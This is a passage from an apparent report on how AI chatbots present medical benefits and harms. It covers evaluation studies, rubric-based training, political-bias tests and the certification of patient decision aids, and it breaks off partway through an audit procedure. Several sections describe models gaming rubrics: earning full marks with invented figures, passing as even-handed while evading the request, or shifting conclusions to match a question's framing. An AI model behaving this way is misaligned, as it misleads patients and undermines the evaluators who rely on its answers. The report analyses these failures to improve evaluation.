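Scores also depend on which questions are asked. In *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four chatbots on 27 July 2026 with 17 questions about primary aldosteronism, a condition in which the adrenal glands make too much of a hormone that raises blood pressure. Only two of the questions were about treatment. DISCERN has no "not applicable" option, so an answer about symptoms got the lowest mark on every treatment item that didn't apply to it.

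| Chatbot | Median, all 17 questions | Median, two treatment questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (ChatGPT Plus) | 33 | 49 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 | 51 |
| Perplexity | 42 | 53 |
| Copilot | 43 | 48.5 |

Copilot ranked first on the full set and last on the two treatment questions, which are too few for a reliable ranking. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are the newest models in these studies, so the scores may not apply to assistants released since July 2026.

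Raters can disagree so much that small differences between models' scores are meaningless. *Evaluation and Comparison of Large Language Model Responses to Frequently Asked Questions* (Polat, Koncalıoğlu et al., 2026) reports a test of four models in autumn 2025 on questions about a common kind of knee pain. The median scores were 53.5 for GPT-5, 54.75 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 55 for Grok 4 and 55.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 scored significantly lower than the others when the researchers averaged the ratings from four surgeons, but the models no longer differed significantly when the researchers used the median of those ratings. Agreement between the surgeons was moderate for two models and poor for the other two. For Grok 4, the surgeons disagreed with each other more than the answers differed in quality.

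DISCERN also rates a document as if everyone reads it from start to finish. Stephenson-Moe and colleagues pasted each chatbot's ten answers into one file and rated the file. A patient who asked only one of those questions would have seen about a tenth of it. But a patient could have asked what happens without treatment and received information the file lacked. None of these studies tested such follow-up questions, so their scores could be too high for a user who stops early and too low for one who keeps asking. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their instruments, designed mainly for static text, don't fully capture follow-up.

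### Do the answers contain usable numbers?

Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI*, come closest to testing whether AI answers contain the numbers a decision aid should. In October 2024 they asked 300 British adults to look up breast or prostate cancer screening with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Mistral Large. Raters scored the answers on two checklists, whose criteria include numbers for benefits and harms, the group those numbers apply to and the quality of the evidence. The answers participants got without guidance scored about 17% of the possible points on one checklist and 13% on the other.

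The way people asked explains some of this. Their typical prompt was seven words long. Their task was to find out about screening in general, but two-thirds of the points on the second checklist depended on comparing the benefits and harms of a particular test. Half the participants received a reminder to ask about their options, the advantages and risks of each, and how likely these are. The reminder improved the answers modestly.

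But better questions didn't solve the problem. In a separate test, the researchers wrote expert prompts, some of which explicitly asked for absolute effects. The GPT and Gemini models still scored less than half the possible points, and the Mistral model did somewhat better. All three models are more than two years old, and newer ones may well give more figures.

The results are total scores, so they don't show how many answers gave a relative risk without the baseline or paired a relative benefit with an absolute harm. Sedrakyan and Shih counted such mismatches in medical journals, but no one seems to have done this for AI answers. It would be simple to do, since a rater would only need to record, for each benefit and harm, whether the figure was relative or absolute and whether the answer gave the baseline, the time frame and the size of the group.

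Other experiments have tested how models translate between numbers and words. Drug leaflets in Europe use fixed terms for how often side effects occur. A "common" side effect affects 1% to 10% of users, and a "rare" one affects 0.01% to 0.1%. In March 2025, *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) asked four chatbots what such words mean. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 gave no number in about 93% of their answers, Grok 2.0 in 76% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 31%. The chatbots omitted numbers more often when the question sounded anxious or the condition was serious.

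When the researchers required a number, the models' estimates averaged 36% for "common" and 4.2% for "rare", about 40 times the official maximum for "rare". An assistant that explained a leaflet this way would make the drug look much more dangerous than it is. Lay people guess even higher (59% and 10%), so the assistant would reduce their error but not eliminate it.

AI models can also be unreliable at putting probabilities into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models on sets of simulated predictions, for example about cancer or a severe allergic reaction to a drug. For each set, the models had to choose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and a second phrase for how certain the prediction was. They mostly chose the same phrase when given the same numbers again, but their choices did not reliably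 follow the size of the numbers, so a model might use a stronger phrase for a smaller chance. They did worse on certainty than on likelihood. Most were small open models, though GPT-5.4 was among them. Giving the models the calculated summary figures didn't solve the problem, which suggests that it lies in choosing the words.

Assistants should give event rates as numbers whenever the source does. If a source gives only a word such as "rare", the assistant should look up the word's official definition.

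### Does the wording of the question change the answer?

Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, tested how much the wording of a question changes a model's answer when the evidence stays the same. They took trial abstracts from Cochrane reviews and wrote paired questions, such as "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?". Eight models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, answered both questions in each pair from the same abstracts. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged whether each answer described the outcome as higher, lower or the same with the treatment, or as uncertain.

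The study covers 6,614 question pairs. For comparison, the researchers also had the models answer the positive question twice.

| Questions | Same positive question twice: conclusions agreed | Opposite framings: conclusions agreed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.2% | 72.0% | 4.2 points |
| Single questions | 75.4% | 72.4% | 3.0 points |
| Four-turn conversations | 78.4% | 70.7% | 7.7 points |

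In the longer conversations, the simulated patient kept pressing the model after the opening question, first mentioning a friend's experience and online testimonials, then asking for confirmation ("that's safe right?" or "that's dangerous right?"), and finally thanking the model for its supposed advice. The gap generally grew with each turn, though GPT-5.1 seemed to be an exception.

The framing effect is real but fairly small. About 24 of every 100 pairs of answers to identically worded questions reached different conclusions, and opposite framing added about four more. Ordinary variation between answers is therefore the larger problem, at least for single questions. Some of these disagreements are mild, such as when one answer finds a benefit and the other calls the evidence uncertain. The agreement rates don't show whether the answers moved towards the view implied by the question.

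Simple text comparisons would have missed the effect, because pairs of answers with opposite framings cited much the same studies and were nearly as similar in wording as pairs with the same framing. Plain language made no detectable difference, although Yun and colleagues had expected it to make the models easier to sway.

The experiment may understate the effect in normal use, because the researchers chose the documents. An assistant that searches the web for "why X doesn't work" will probably find different pages from one that searches for "benefits of X". But few patients would ask how ineffective a treatment is.

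Two other simulations tested whether a patient's voice or beliefs shift the result in a particular direction. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, published in June 2026, patients' biased accounts moved models towards the wrong diagnosis that the patient preferred. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, from August 2026, concerns brain aneurysms that have not burst, which doctors can treat or monitor. ChatGPT recommended treatment more often than a team of specialists did, regardless of how the researchers worded the case. Gemini did so only when the researchers described the patient in the third person. Claude showed no significant lean, and no model leaned significantly towards monitoring.

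A checklist for balance can easily miss a lean towards treatment, since an answer may list both options fairly and still recommend the more drastic one. The aneurysm study also shows that rewording the question can help, because Gemini's lean disappeared when the patient spoke in the first person.

### Purpose-built assistants

Some developers build assistants for a single medical subject. Owens and Leonard (2025), in *Evaluating an AI Chatbot “Prostate Cancer Info”*, describe a custom version of ChatGPT that draws only on peer-reviewed research and the websites of leading cancer organisations. They tested it on 23 questions for accuracy, completeness and readability. Restricting the sources may prevent some errors, but it doesn't guarantee balance, because medical journals and official leaflets often present benefits and harms unevenly.

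*An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues, 2026) describes an aid that recommends treatment, which an IPDAS aid does not do. Juvenile idiopathic arthritis is chronic joint inflammation that begins before age 16. Patients fill in a questionnaire about their preferences, and OpenAI's o3 model combines their answers with their medical data and a library of guidelines and studies. The model then proposes up to two drug treatment plans for patients to discuss with their doctor.

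Three specialists rated the tool's output for ten real cases with invented patient preferences. They rated it acceptable 97% of the time for safety and for acknowledging the patient's preferences, but only 70% of the time for the choice of treatment and 60% for factual consistency. In three cases, the tool proposed the drug methotrexate because it had seemed to work before, although the patient had been taking it with another drug.

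The specialists also chose treatments for the same cases. The model's plan matched each specialist's in 10% of cases, but the specialists matched each other in only 0% to 10%. This low agreement suggests that several treatments are often defensible, and it doesn't prove that the model chose badly. Having several defensible treatments is a strong reason not to narrow the choice to two, because a patient can't ask about a third plan that the tool left out, and the specialist who reviews the proposals may not think of it either.

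Barbaric and colleagues showed the tool to 34 patients, who saw it as a way to prepare for appointments and expected their doctor to make the final decision. Two-thirds thought it would make choosing a medicine easier. One worried that patients would trust the AI too much, causing tension with doctors. The participants had seen only a short demonstration, so it is unknown how they would react to a plan for their own treatment.

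Many patients valued the questionnaire, which made them think about what mattered to them, and valued having their medical history in one place. Neither feature requires a recommendation, so the developers could keep both and have the model describe every treatment that the guidelines allow for that patient, with the benefits and harms of each.

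## Which presentation rules can be trained into an AI assistant?

Developers can train an assistant to give benefits and harms in the same format by rewarding answers that do so. Rules about evidence are harder to train, because a model can write a convincing citation without having a source. Training also can't establish who paid for an assistant, and users still have to work out for themselves what matters most to them.

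### How a written rule reaches a model

Take the rule that an answer should give the risk both with and without a treatment. Developers have several ways to get such a rule into a model, and they usually combine them:

1. They write the rule into a specification, a document that describes how the model should behave. This changes nothing in the model by itself, but it guides the people and programs that do the rest.
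2. They collect example answers that follow the rule and train the model to predict them piece by piece. The model becomes more likely to write "4 in 100 without the drug and 3 in 100 with it".
3. They ask people, or another model, which of two answers to the same question is better. A separate reward model learns to predict these choices, and the developers adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. Training by trial and reward in this way is called reinforcement learning.
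4. They use a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader (usually another model) marks one by one. The total mark is the reward.
5. They put the rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation.

Anthropic's Alignment Science blog names two methods that tie training closely to the specification. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model judges answers by written principles. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, a model learns to reason about the relevant rules before it answers. The blog also warns that the training signal becomes less clear when the specification leaves conflicts between principles unresolved.

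A principle that favours balance can easily conflict with one that favours brevity. Anthropic's *CCAI public comparison 2023* (2023), from an experiment with public input, lists principles for choosing between two answers. One favours "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation", while another favours clear and concise answers. If a short answer omits the harms and a longer one includes them, these principles could support either choice.

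In 2024, Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues examined the human comparisons that developers use in training and found that raters tended to mark down answers that expressed uncertainty. An assistant trained on such choices learns to sound confident. Users' complaints after release can have the same effect. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update to ChatGPT in March 2026 responded to user feedback by reducing "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". Cutting empty caveats is an improvement, but some caveats are useful, such as a statement that the trials were small. A rubric can protect such a statement by scoring it separately, so that a rater's general preference for confident answers doesn't determine whether it is rewarded.

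Putting a rule in the system prompt is the quickest way to add it, but also makes it the easiest to lose. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports that the company's system prompt makes a substantial difference to Claude's answers on politics but is not foolproof. Businesses that build their own products on Claude don't have to adopt Anthropic's standards for those answers. A balance rule that should also hold in a hospital's assistant therefore has to be trained into the model, and the hospital's instructions may still override it.

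### What the developers already ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains several rules similar to balance in decision aids. The October 2025 version forbids the assistant to steer users towards its own agenda, including by "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". On questions with several perspectives, the assistant should "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". On medical matters, it should inform users without giving definitive advice better left to a licensed professional. None of these rules mentions absolute risks, denominators or time frames.

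OpenAI's release notes list no change to these rules in the December 2025 or August 2026 revisions, but the August revision clarified how the assistant should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters because patients' questions often contain mistakes. Yun and colleagues cite a study in which leading models corrected false assumptions in questions about cancer less than half the time.

According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Claude's constitution, the company's specification for the model, calls for treating political viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". Anthropic and OpenAI both justify neutrality by appealing to the user's autonomy. Anthropic says that a model fails to respect the user's independence if it argues more persuasively for one side. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it doesn't want models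 to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because "we value human autonomy and intellectual freedom".

Giving both sides equal depth would be a poor rule for medicine. Suppose a second invented drug prevents 1 stroke per 100 people and causes 10 serious bleeds. An answer with one paragraph for the drug and one against it would make a bad option look like a close call. OpenAI's word "proportionately" is better, and OpenAI also tells the assistant in its specification not to resort to "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists. But someone still has to judge what is proportionate, and a model that leans towards treatment will give the benefits too much weight.

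Rules about format avoid much of this problem. An answer that states "1 fewer stroke and 10 more bleeds per 100 people over five years" presents both outcomes in the same format, and the reader can still see that they are not equal. Developers should therefore train models to present each option in the same format and equally completely, with the length depending on how much there is to report about it.

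A specification also describes how a developer wants its models to behave, which may differ from what they do. *SpecEval* (2025) therefore measures how closely models follow these documents.

### Four kinds of rule

IPDAS wrote its criteria for documents and the people who make them. For an assistant, it helps to sort them by what they govern.

| What the rule governs | Examples | What training can do |
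|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer | Event rates, one denominator, one time frame, both positive and negative frames | Most of the work |
| Evidence | All options with their benefits and harms, best available evidence, citations, date | Part of it, if the model can consult sources |
| Producer | Funding, users' part in development, update policy | Nothing, because the developer has to act |
| User's thinking | Values clarification | Make the assistant ask, but not make the user reflect |

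Rules about form suit training best because a grader can check them from the answer alone. For example, a grader can check that two risks share a denominator without relying on medical knowledge or taste. A model that has the event rates needs no other facts to follow that rule.

A grader can't apply the evidence rules from the answer alone. It needs a list of the options to check that the answer covers them all, and it needs to read the cited source to check that it supports the claim. Yun and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4, with access to retrieved sources, gave fully substantiated answers to only 30% of questions from the public. Training can teach a model to search, to prefer systematic reviews to single trials and to report a review's date, but the search still has to find the right page. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* describes versions of OpenAI's models,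 released on 24 November 2026 for health care businesses, that can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and return cited findings. Searching such an index is a better basis for the evidence rules than relying on the model's memory.

The date rule also means something different for an AI assistant. Every answer is new, so its date doesn't show how old the content is, and users need the dates of the sources instead. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, came out in September 2026, but its training data ended in June. Without a search, its answer to a question in December could miss a trial published in July.

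Producer rules concern what a company does, so a model can at most repeat what the company has told it. If a developer trained an assistant to state that no drug company had paid for it, the assistant would keep stating this after the developer signed a contract with one. The developer has to publish such facts and keep them current. Some of this already happens. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes surveying more than 1,000 people about how the company's models should behave and changing the Model Spec where respondents disagreed with it. This resembles the IPDAS criterion on involving users in development, although the survey covered behaviour in general and didn't test whether patients understand an answer about surgery.

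Values clarification is partly trainable. A model can learn to ask a man with cancer whether he fears incontinence more than the spread of the disease, and a grader can check that it did, but neither can make him think about the question. If the model adds such a question to every answer by rote, users may also start to skip it, as they do the notice that AI can make mistakes.

Many users want a recommendation, and an assistant that answers every request for one with another question will irritate them. The Model Spec tends to leave personal decisions to the user. In one of its examples, someone asks whether to break up with a partner, and OpenAI counts a plain "yes" as a violation. For a medical choice, the assistant can go further by giving conditional advice, which still leaves the decision to the user. It might tell the man that surveillance fits better if he most wants to avoid incontinence,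 and surgery if he can't bear knowing the cancer is there. If he then states his priority, the assistant can name the option that fits it. An IPDAS aid wouldn't name an option for him, but a leaflet also has no way to take his reasons into account.

### A worked rubric

Suppose someone asks whether to take the invented drug from earlier sections to prevent a stroke. An ordinary answer might read:

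> This drug lowers the risk of stroke by 25%. Studies show it works well, although about 1 extra person in 100 has a serious bleed. You could also do without it and try to lower your blood pressure instead. For most people at risk of a stroke, though, the benefits outweigh the risks, so the drug is usually worth taking.

The figures are a case of mismatched framing, and the last sentence presents a value judgement as a medical fact. A six-item rubric catches the mismatch, and this answer would satisfy it in full:

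> Out of 100 people who don't take the drug, 4 have a stroke within five years and 96 don't. Out of 100 who take it, 3 have a stroke and 97 don't. Serious bleeding affects 1 in 100 without the drug (99 have none) and 2 in 100 with it (98 have none) over the same period. These figures come from one large trial, linked below, and no second trial has confirmed them. You could also try to lower your blood pressure instead of taking the drug. Which would worry you more, a stroke or a serious bleed?

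| Criterion | Points | Ordinary answer | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the risks of stroke and serious bleeding, with and without the drug | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Uses one group size and one period for all of them | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Counts the people who avoid each event as well as those who have it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions not taking the drug and at least one other way to lower the risk | 2 | 2 | 2 |
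| Names the source and describes how good the evidence is | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Asks which outcome matters more to the user | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 2 | 9 |

The first three items concern form, the next two concern evidence, and the last concerns the user's thinking. No item covers the producer. The revised answer is about 50% longer than the ordinary one, so a developer who also rewards brevity would have to decide whether brevity or meeting these items matters more here.

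In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the training compares each answer's score with the average. If four answers score 2, 2, 4 and 8 points, the average is 4, so the model becomes more likely to write answers like the one that scored 8 and less likely to write answers like the two that scored 2. If the rubric gives a point for saying how many people avoid a stroke, but none of the four answers does so, the model doesn't learn to include that number. The Dutch audit found that human writers seldom include it either. Developers would need to supply example answers first and then use the rubric.

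The rubric also has a serious flaw, because a model can earn all 9 points with invented numbers. A grader that sees only the answer can't tell a real "4 in 100" from a made-up one, so the training would reward whichever is easier for the model to produce. Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued in 2025 that models make things up partly because most tests give points for a lucky guess and none for saying "I don't know". The tendency hasn't gone away. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, without sources to consult, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than its predecessor and gave more correct and more incorrect answers.

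The remedy is to give the grader the source and take points away for any figure that the source doesn't support. Four of the 9 points depend on numbers. If a wrong set of numbers loses *k* points and a right set earns 4, a model that has a probability *p* of guessing right gains from guessing only when

4*p* − *k*(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > *k* / (*k* + 4)

With a penalty of 4 points, guessing raises the model's expected score once it is more than 50% sure, but with a penalty of 36 it has to be more than 90% sure. The developer chooses how cautious the assistant should be by setting the penalty, and a very heavy one will teach it to withhold figures it could have given. Some treatments have no reliable estimates, so the first item should also accept a statement that there are none. The grader has to check that statement, or the model will learn to make it even when reliable estimates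 exist.

### Doctors' rubrics for health answers

Developers already use rubrics of this kind for health. The best known is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries wrote criteria for judging the last answer in each. There are more than 48,000 criteria, worth between −10 and +10 points. A model marks the answers, and the score is

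score = points for the criteria met / all the positive points available

Negative points let the doctors penalise dangerous or false statements, which the six-item rubric above could not do. In OpenAI's tests, the grading model agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other.

HealthBench has become a standard test. Anthropic's system card of September 2026 reports results on it and on a successor, HealthBench Professional. But HealthBench is only a partial precedent for testing balance, because doctors wrote separate criteria for each conversation, most of them about accuracy and completeness. An answer about a drug may earn full marks without a denominator if the doctor who wrote the criteria for that conversation didn't ask for one. The total score can't show how often an assistant pairs a relative benefit with an absolute harm. To measure that, someone would have to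 add the same few format criteria to every conversation that involves a choice between treatments.

There is some evidence that training on rubrics works. In 2025, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, trained a small model on medical questions with a rubric for each one. It scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench than a model trained with a single overall rating per answer. The absolute gain was modest because the small model started from a low score. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to meet written criteria of this sort. It doesn't show that patients understood the model's answers better or chose differently.

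### Political even-handedness as a precedent

Developers have gone furthest in training and testing for balance on politics. Since early 2024, Anthropic has given Claude character training, which uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a written list of traits. One trait reads, in part, "I try to discuss political topics as objectively and fairly as possible". The company tests the result with pairs of prompts that approach the same topic from opposing sides, such as a request for an essay defending Republican health policy and another for an essay defending Democratic health policy. A grading model checks whether the two answers show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

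In November 2025, Anthropic ran 1,350 such pairs on six models. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated 97% of the pairs even-handedly, followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%). The comparison wasn't quite equal, because the Claude models had a system prompt telling them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96%.

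OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic worded in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias. One of the three most common kinds was asymmetric coverage, which means emphasising one legitimate viewpoint or leaving others out. This is close to what IPDAS means by imbalance. Emotionally charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones.

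OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models show about 30% less political bias than older models, and that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of it. Decision aids present drug trial results as absolute differences and state which group each percentage describes, and both of OpenAI's numbers need the same treatment. The older models scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, so a 30% reduction amounts to 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 0.01% is a share of all answers, including nonpolitical ones, so it doesn't show how often political answers are biased.

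These evaluations show that developers can define a vague ideal well enough to score thousands of answers against it. They don't isolate the effect of training, because neither company compared otherwise identical models with and without it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a design that could. The researchers generated 3,240 new pairs of political prompts and planned three versions of the training. One labels each example with the editorial perspective of its target article, one shuffles those labels, and one has no labels. When the models are used, the label "UNBIASED" should produce more even-handed answers only from the model trained with correct labels. A medical version could label answers by whether they present benefits and harms in the same format.

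Scores also depend on the grader. In *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), three grading models from different developers scored the same pairs of political texts, which 11 models had written in 16 languages. One grader rated 85.9% of the pairs even-handed and another 97.2%. That gap is wider than the one between GPT-5 and Gemini in Anthropic's test. But the graders agreed on which topics scored worst and which side the texts favoured. A developer can therefore use such scores to find weak spots, but shouldn't read much into a difference of a few points between models.

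A model can also meet the wording of a rubric and miss its purpose. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 graded a sample of the answers. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed even though one answer sounded helpful and neutral without doing what the user had asked. A model trained on those grades could learn to be pleasantly evasive. Similarly, a medical answer might get credit for covering harms by listing a trivial drawback, or give "4 in 100" and "3 in 100" and then call the drug a breakthrough. Specific criteria are harder to game than general ones, and developers can add more when they find new loopholes, but they need people to read samples of the answers to find them.

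Two features of the political tests would do harm if developers copied them for medicine. The first is the requirement that both sides have similarly strong evidence. Two essays on tax policy may meet it, but an honest case for a useless drug will always have weaker evidence than one for a good drug, and a model rewarded for closing that gap would have to exaggerate the first case or understate the second. The second feature is that the tests compare pairs of answers to opposing requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated 94% of pairs even-handedly, yet only 35% of its answers acknowledged an opposing view. That is reasonable when the user has asked for a persuasive essay. But a patient who asks about the benefits of surgery sees only one answer, and it doesn't help him that the model would have described the harms just as thoroughly to someone else.

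## How are decision aids certified, and could AI assistants be audited in the same way?

A developer that trains an assistant with a rubric is assessing its own work. Patient decision aids get some outside checks, which range from a state certificate with legal force to a form that the aid's makers fill in. None of these schemes would work for an assistant without changes, because they all review a finished document.

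### Washington's certificate

Washington is the only American state that certifies patient decision aids. In the early 2000s the researcher Jack Wennberg told the state's leaders how much medical care differed between regions. Lawmakers wanted to reduce this variation without restricting patients' choices, according to *Washington State Shared Decision Making Workshop* (2024), slides from the Washington State Health Care Authority, which buys health care for the state. In 2007 they passed a law that gives doctors who use a certified aid extra protection against lawsuits. No national organisation was certifying aids, so in 2012 lawmakers let the agency's medical director certify them. The agency opened applications in April 2016 and certified its first five aids, all on maternity care, that year.

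The protection concerns informed consent. If a surgeon accused of operating without it produces a signed consent form, the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 7.70.060* requires the patient to show that the consent was more likely than not uninformed. If the patient instead signed a statement that they and the surgeon had used a certified aid to make the decision together, the patient needs "clear and convincing evidence", which is much harder to produce. The statement must describe the aid and confirm that the patient understands the alternatives, including no treatment. Doctors don't have to use an aid, and a court can't treat the lack of one as evidence that consent was missing.

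By law, an aid must give a "balanced presentation" of the options, benefits and harms. The certifier's judgement of balance matters a lot because the certificate protects the doctor. If a slanted aid were certified, the patients it misled would find it harder to sue.

According to the Washington State Health Care Authority's *Patient decision aid (PDA) certification process*, the developer applies and pays $3,000 per aid, but the agency waives the fee for aids that are free to the public. The medical director can send the evidence to outside specialists and takes advice from an expert panel. The Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 182-60 WAC Patient Decision Aids* (2021) allows the panel to include clinicians, lawyers, patient representatives and experts on numeracy, and members must declare conflicts of interest. The director makes the final decision, and the developer can't appeal.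 Approval lasts five years. Developers must report any new information that could materially change the aid, and the director can suspend or withdraw a certificate.

The Washington State Health Care Authority's *Patient decision aid (PDA) certification criteria* require developers to disclose conflicts of interest, use high-quality evidence, test the aid with patients and report its reading level. Developers must also describe how they tried to eliminate bias, but this description doesn't prove that they succeeded.

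The agency doesn't let developers claim that a certificate means high quality, or that uncertified aids are worse. This rule is sensible, since the scheme has reviewed few aids. By January 2024 it had certified 44. The Washington State Health Care Authority's *Patient decision aids (PDAs)* listed 31 in June 2025. Of these, 24 were about end-of-life care, including 21 from a single producer, and none was about treating prostate cancer. Twelve of the 31 certificates were due to expire before December 2026, which would leave only 19 aids without renewals or new approvals.

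### National standards without a national certifier

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 provided for national certification of decision aids in the United States, but Congress never appropriated money for it. Elwyn, Durand and Scalia (2016), in *How to ensure the quality and safety of patient decision aids*, argued that the need for certification was growing. Some organisations had heard that using decision aids might bring financial rewards and had begun to count ordinary leaflets as aids.

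The National Quality Forum, a non-profit that endorses measures of health care quality, used a foundation grant to convene 21 experts. *National Standards for the Certification of Patient Decision Aids* (2016) contains their proposals. Seven criteria determine whether a tool is eligible for certification, 12 determine whether it is certified, and six more apply to aids about tests. The list is stricter than IPDAS 5.0 in some ways. For example, aids or their supporting documents must give the probabilities of key outcomes and information about competing interests. But after public comments, the panel dropped a criterion on the uncertainty of the evidence, years before IPDAS moved its own version down a tier.

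The Forum had no lasting way to pay for the work. It considered four sources of money:

- Federal funding was possible under the 2010 law, but none had come.
- Fees would have to come mostly from fewer than ten major developers, and universities might not be able to pay.
- Foundations might pay for a pilot but probably not for permanent operations.
- Drug and device companies could pay into a general fund, provided they had no say in the decisions.

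Two years later, *A proposal for the development of national certification standards* (Elwyn, Burstin and colleagues, 2018) still named the lack of a sustainable financial model as a barrier.

### Self-assessment in England and Norway

England's standards date from 2021 and rely on developers to assess themselves. NICE's *About this framework* divides the standards into essential and enhanced ones, covering an aid's content and its development. An aid that meets the essential standards is good enough to use in practice. Developers and the bodies that commission aids score each standard 2 if the aid meets it, 1 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. Patients and clinicians have a separate checklist. NICE doesn't issue certificates, so there is no application process or expiry date.

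Norway also uses self-assessment, but it publishes the answers. Four regional health authorities are responsible for the aids on the national health portal, Helsenorge, and can develop or acquire them. Each aid must appear with a completed declaration. The Norwegian government's *Tillegg til tildelingsbrev nr. 6* (2017), a letter of instruction to its e-health directorate, adds that all hospital trusts must use the quality-assured aids on the portal.

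The declaration that Helsenorge (2025) published with an aid on psychosis shows the strengths and weaknesses of this approach. The University Hospital of North Norway, which made the aid, gave itself 4 out of 4 for balance because every option has the same structure and appears in a summary table. These features make an even comparison more likely, but a slanted aid could have both. For giving the probabilities of all outcomes, the hospital ticked both 3 and 4, explaining that only drug treatment has figures because there is too little research on the other options. An outside reviewer might well have given a lower mark. Still, anyone can read the explanation and disagree with it, which they couldn't do with a certificate alone.

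Norway is also stricter than IPDAS in requiring aids that give probabilities to use a common denominator. Makers have help judging the research. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Evidence-base for shared decision making tools* describes how the institute searches for systematic reviews and rates the confidence in their results for the national aids.

| | Washington | National Quality Forum (proposal) | England | Norway |
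|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | Developer | Developer | Nobody | Regional health authority publishes |
| Who judges | State medical director | Expert committee | Developer or commissioner | Maker of the aid |
| Who pays | Developer, unless the aid is free | Never settled | No certification fee | Public health authorities |
| How long approval lasts | Five years | Never settled | No approval to expire | Maker states the next revision date |

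No study seems to have shown that any of these schemes improves patients' decisions. The Forum cites a 2012 study in which an American health system performed 26% fewer hip replacements and 38% fewer knee replacements after introducing decision aids. But that study predates Washington's first certification, and it examined the aids themselves, not their certification. Fewer operations are also a poor measure of success. The Washington slides describe a trial among Black patients with severe knee arthritis, who have surgery less often than white patients do. Of those who watched a video aid, 14.9% had a knee replacement within a year, compared with 7.7% of the others.

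### What a certificate assumes

The Washington State Health Care Authority's *Application for Patient Decision Aid Certification* (2018) starts with the title of the aid and the name and address of its developer. Both are easy to provide for a leaflet, but an assistant's answers vary, so a reviewer who approved one answer about prostate surgery would have approved text that patients may never see again.

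It is also unclear who would apply for certification. The company that trained the model and the hospital that wrote its instructions can't vouch for each other's work. If the assistant searches the web, part of its answer comes from pages that neither wrote.

A five-year certificate makes little sense for a model that its developer replaces within months. Researchers were testing GPT-5 in autumn 2025 and GPT-5.5 in July 2026. In Washington State, a developer has 60 days to correct faults in an application and the medical director has another 60 to decide, so a model could go out of use before the state decided whether to certify it.

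If a patient sues years later over informed consent, the court can read the certified leaflet. It could judge what an assistant told the patient only if someone had saved the conversation, including any hidden instructions.

One idea from the American proposals fits assistants better. Elwyn, Durand and Scalia suggested that an organisation with six or more aids could become a certified developer. The certifier would review how the organisation makes its aids and test a random sample of them. The Forum's panel preferred to begin with individual aids, to learn how much quality varied within one organisation. An auditor of an assistant has to begin with a sample of its answers, because there is no individual document to approve. The result would be an estimate of how often the tested version fails, and it would apply only to that version.

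### An audit, step by step

An audit of how evenly an assistant presents medical choices could work like this:

1. **Choose the decisions.** The auditor picks decisions for which a good published aid exists, such as IQWiG's on low-risk prostate cancer. Specialists turn each aid into a reference list of options, outcomes and acceptable figures. Where good sources count outcomes differently, as IQWiG and NICE do for erection problems, the list should accept either figure if the answer explains what it counts.
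2. **Write questions that patients would ask.** These should be short and sometimes vague, as real ones are. Each decision needs a neutral version, one that leans towards treatment ("How soon should I have surgery?") and one that leans away from it ("Can I just leave it?").
3. **Swap the order of the options.** Half the questions mention surgery before surveillance and half mention it after. If the assistant tends to favour whichever comes first, the two halves will differ.
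4. **Repeat each question in a new conversation.** The auditor records the date, the model version and the settings, and uses the same app as the public.
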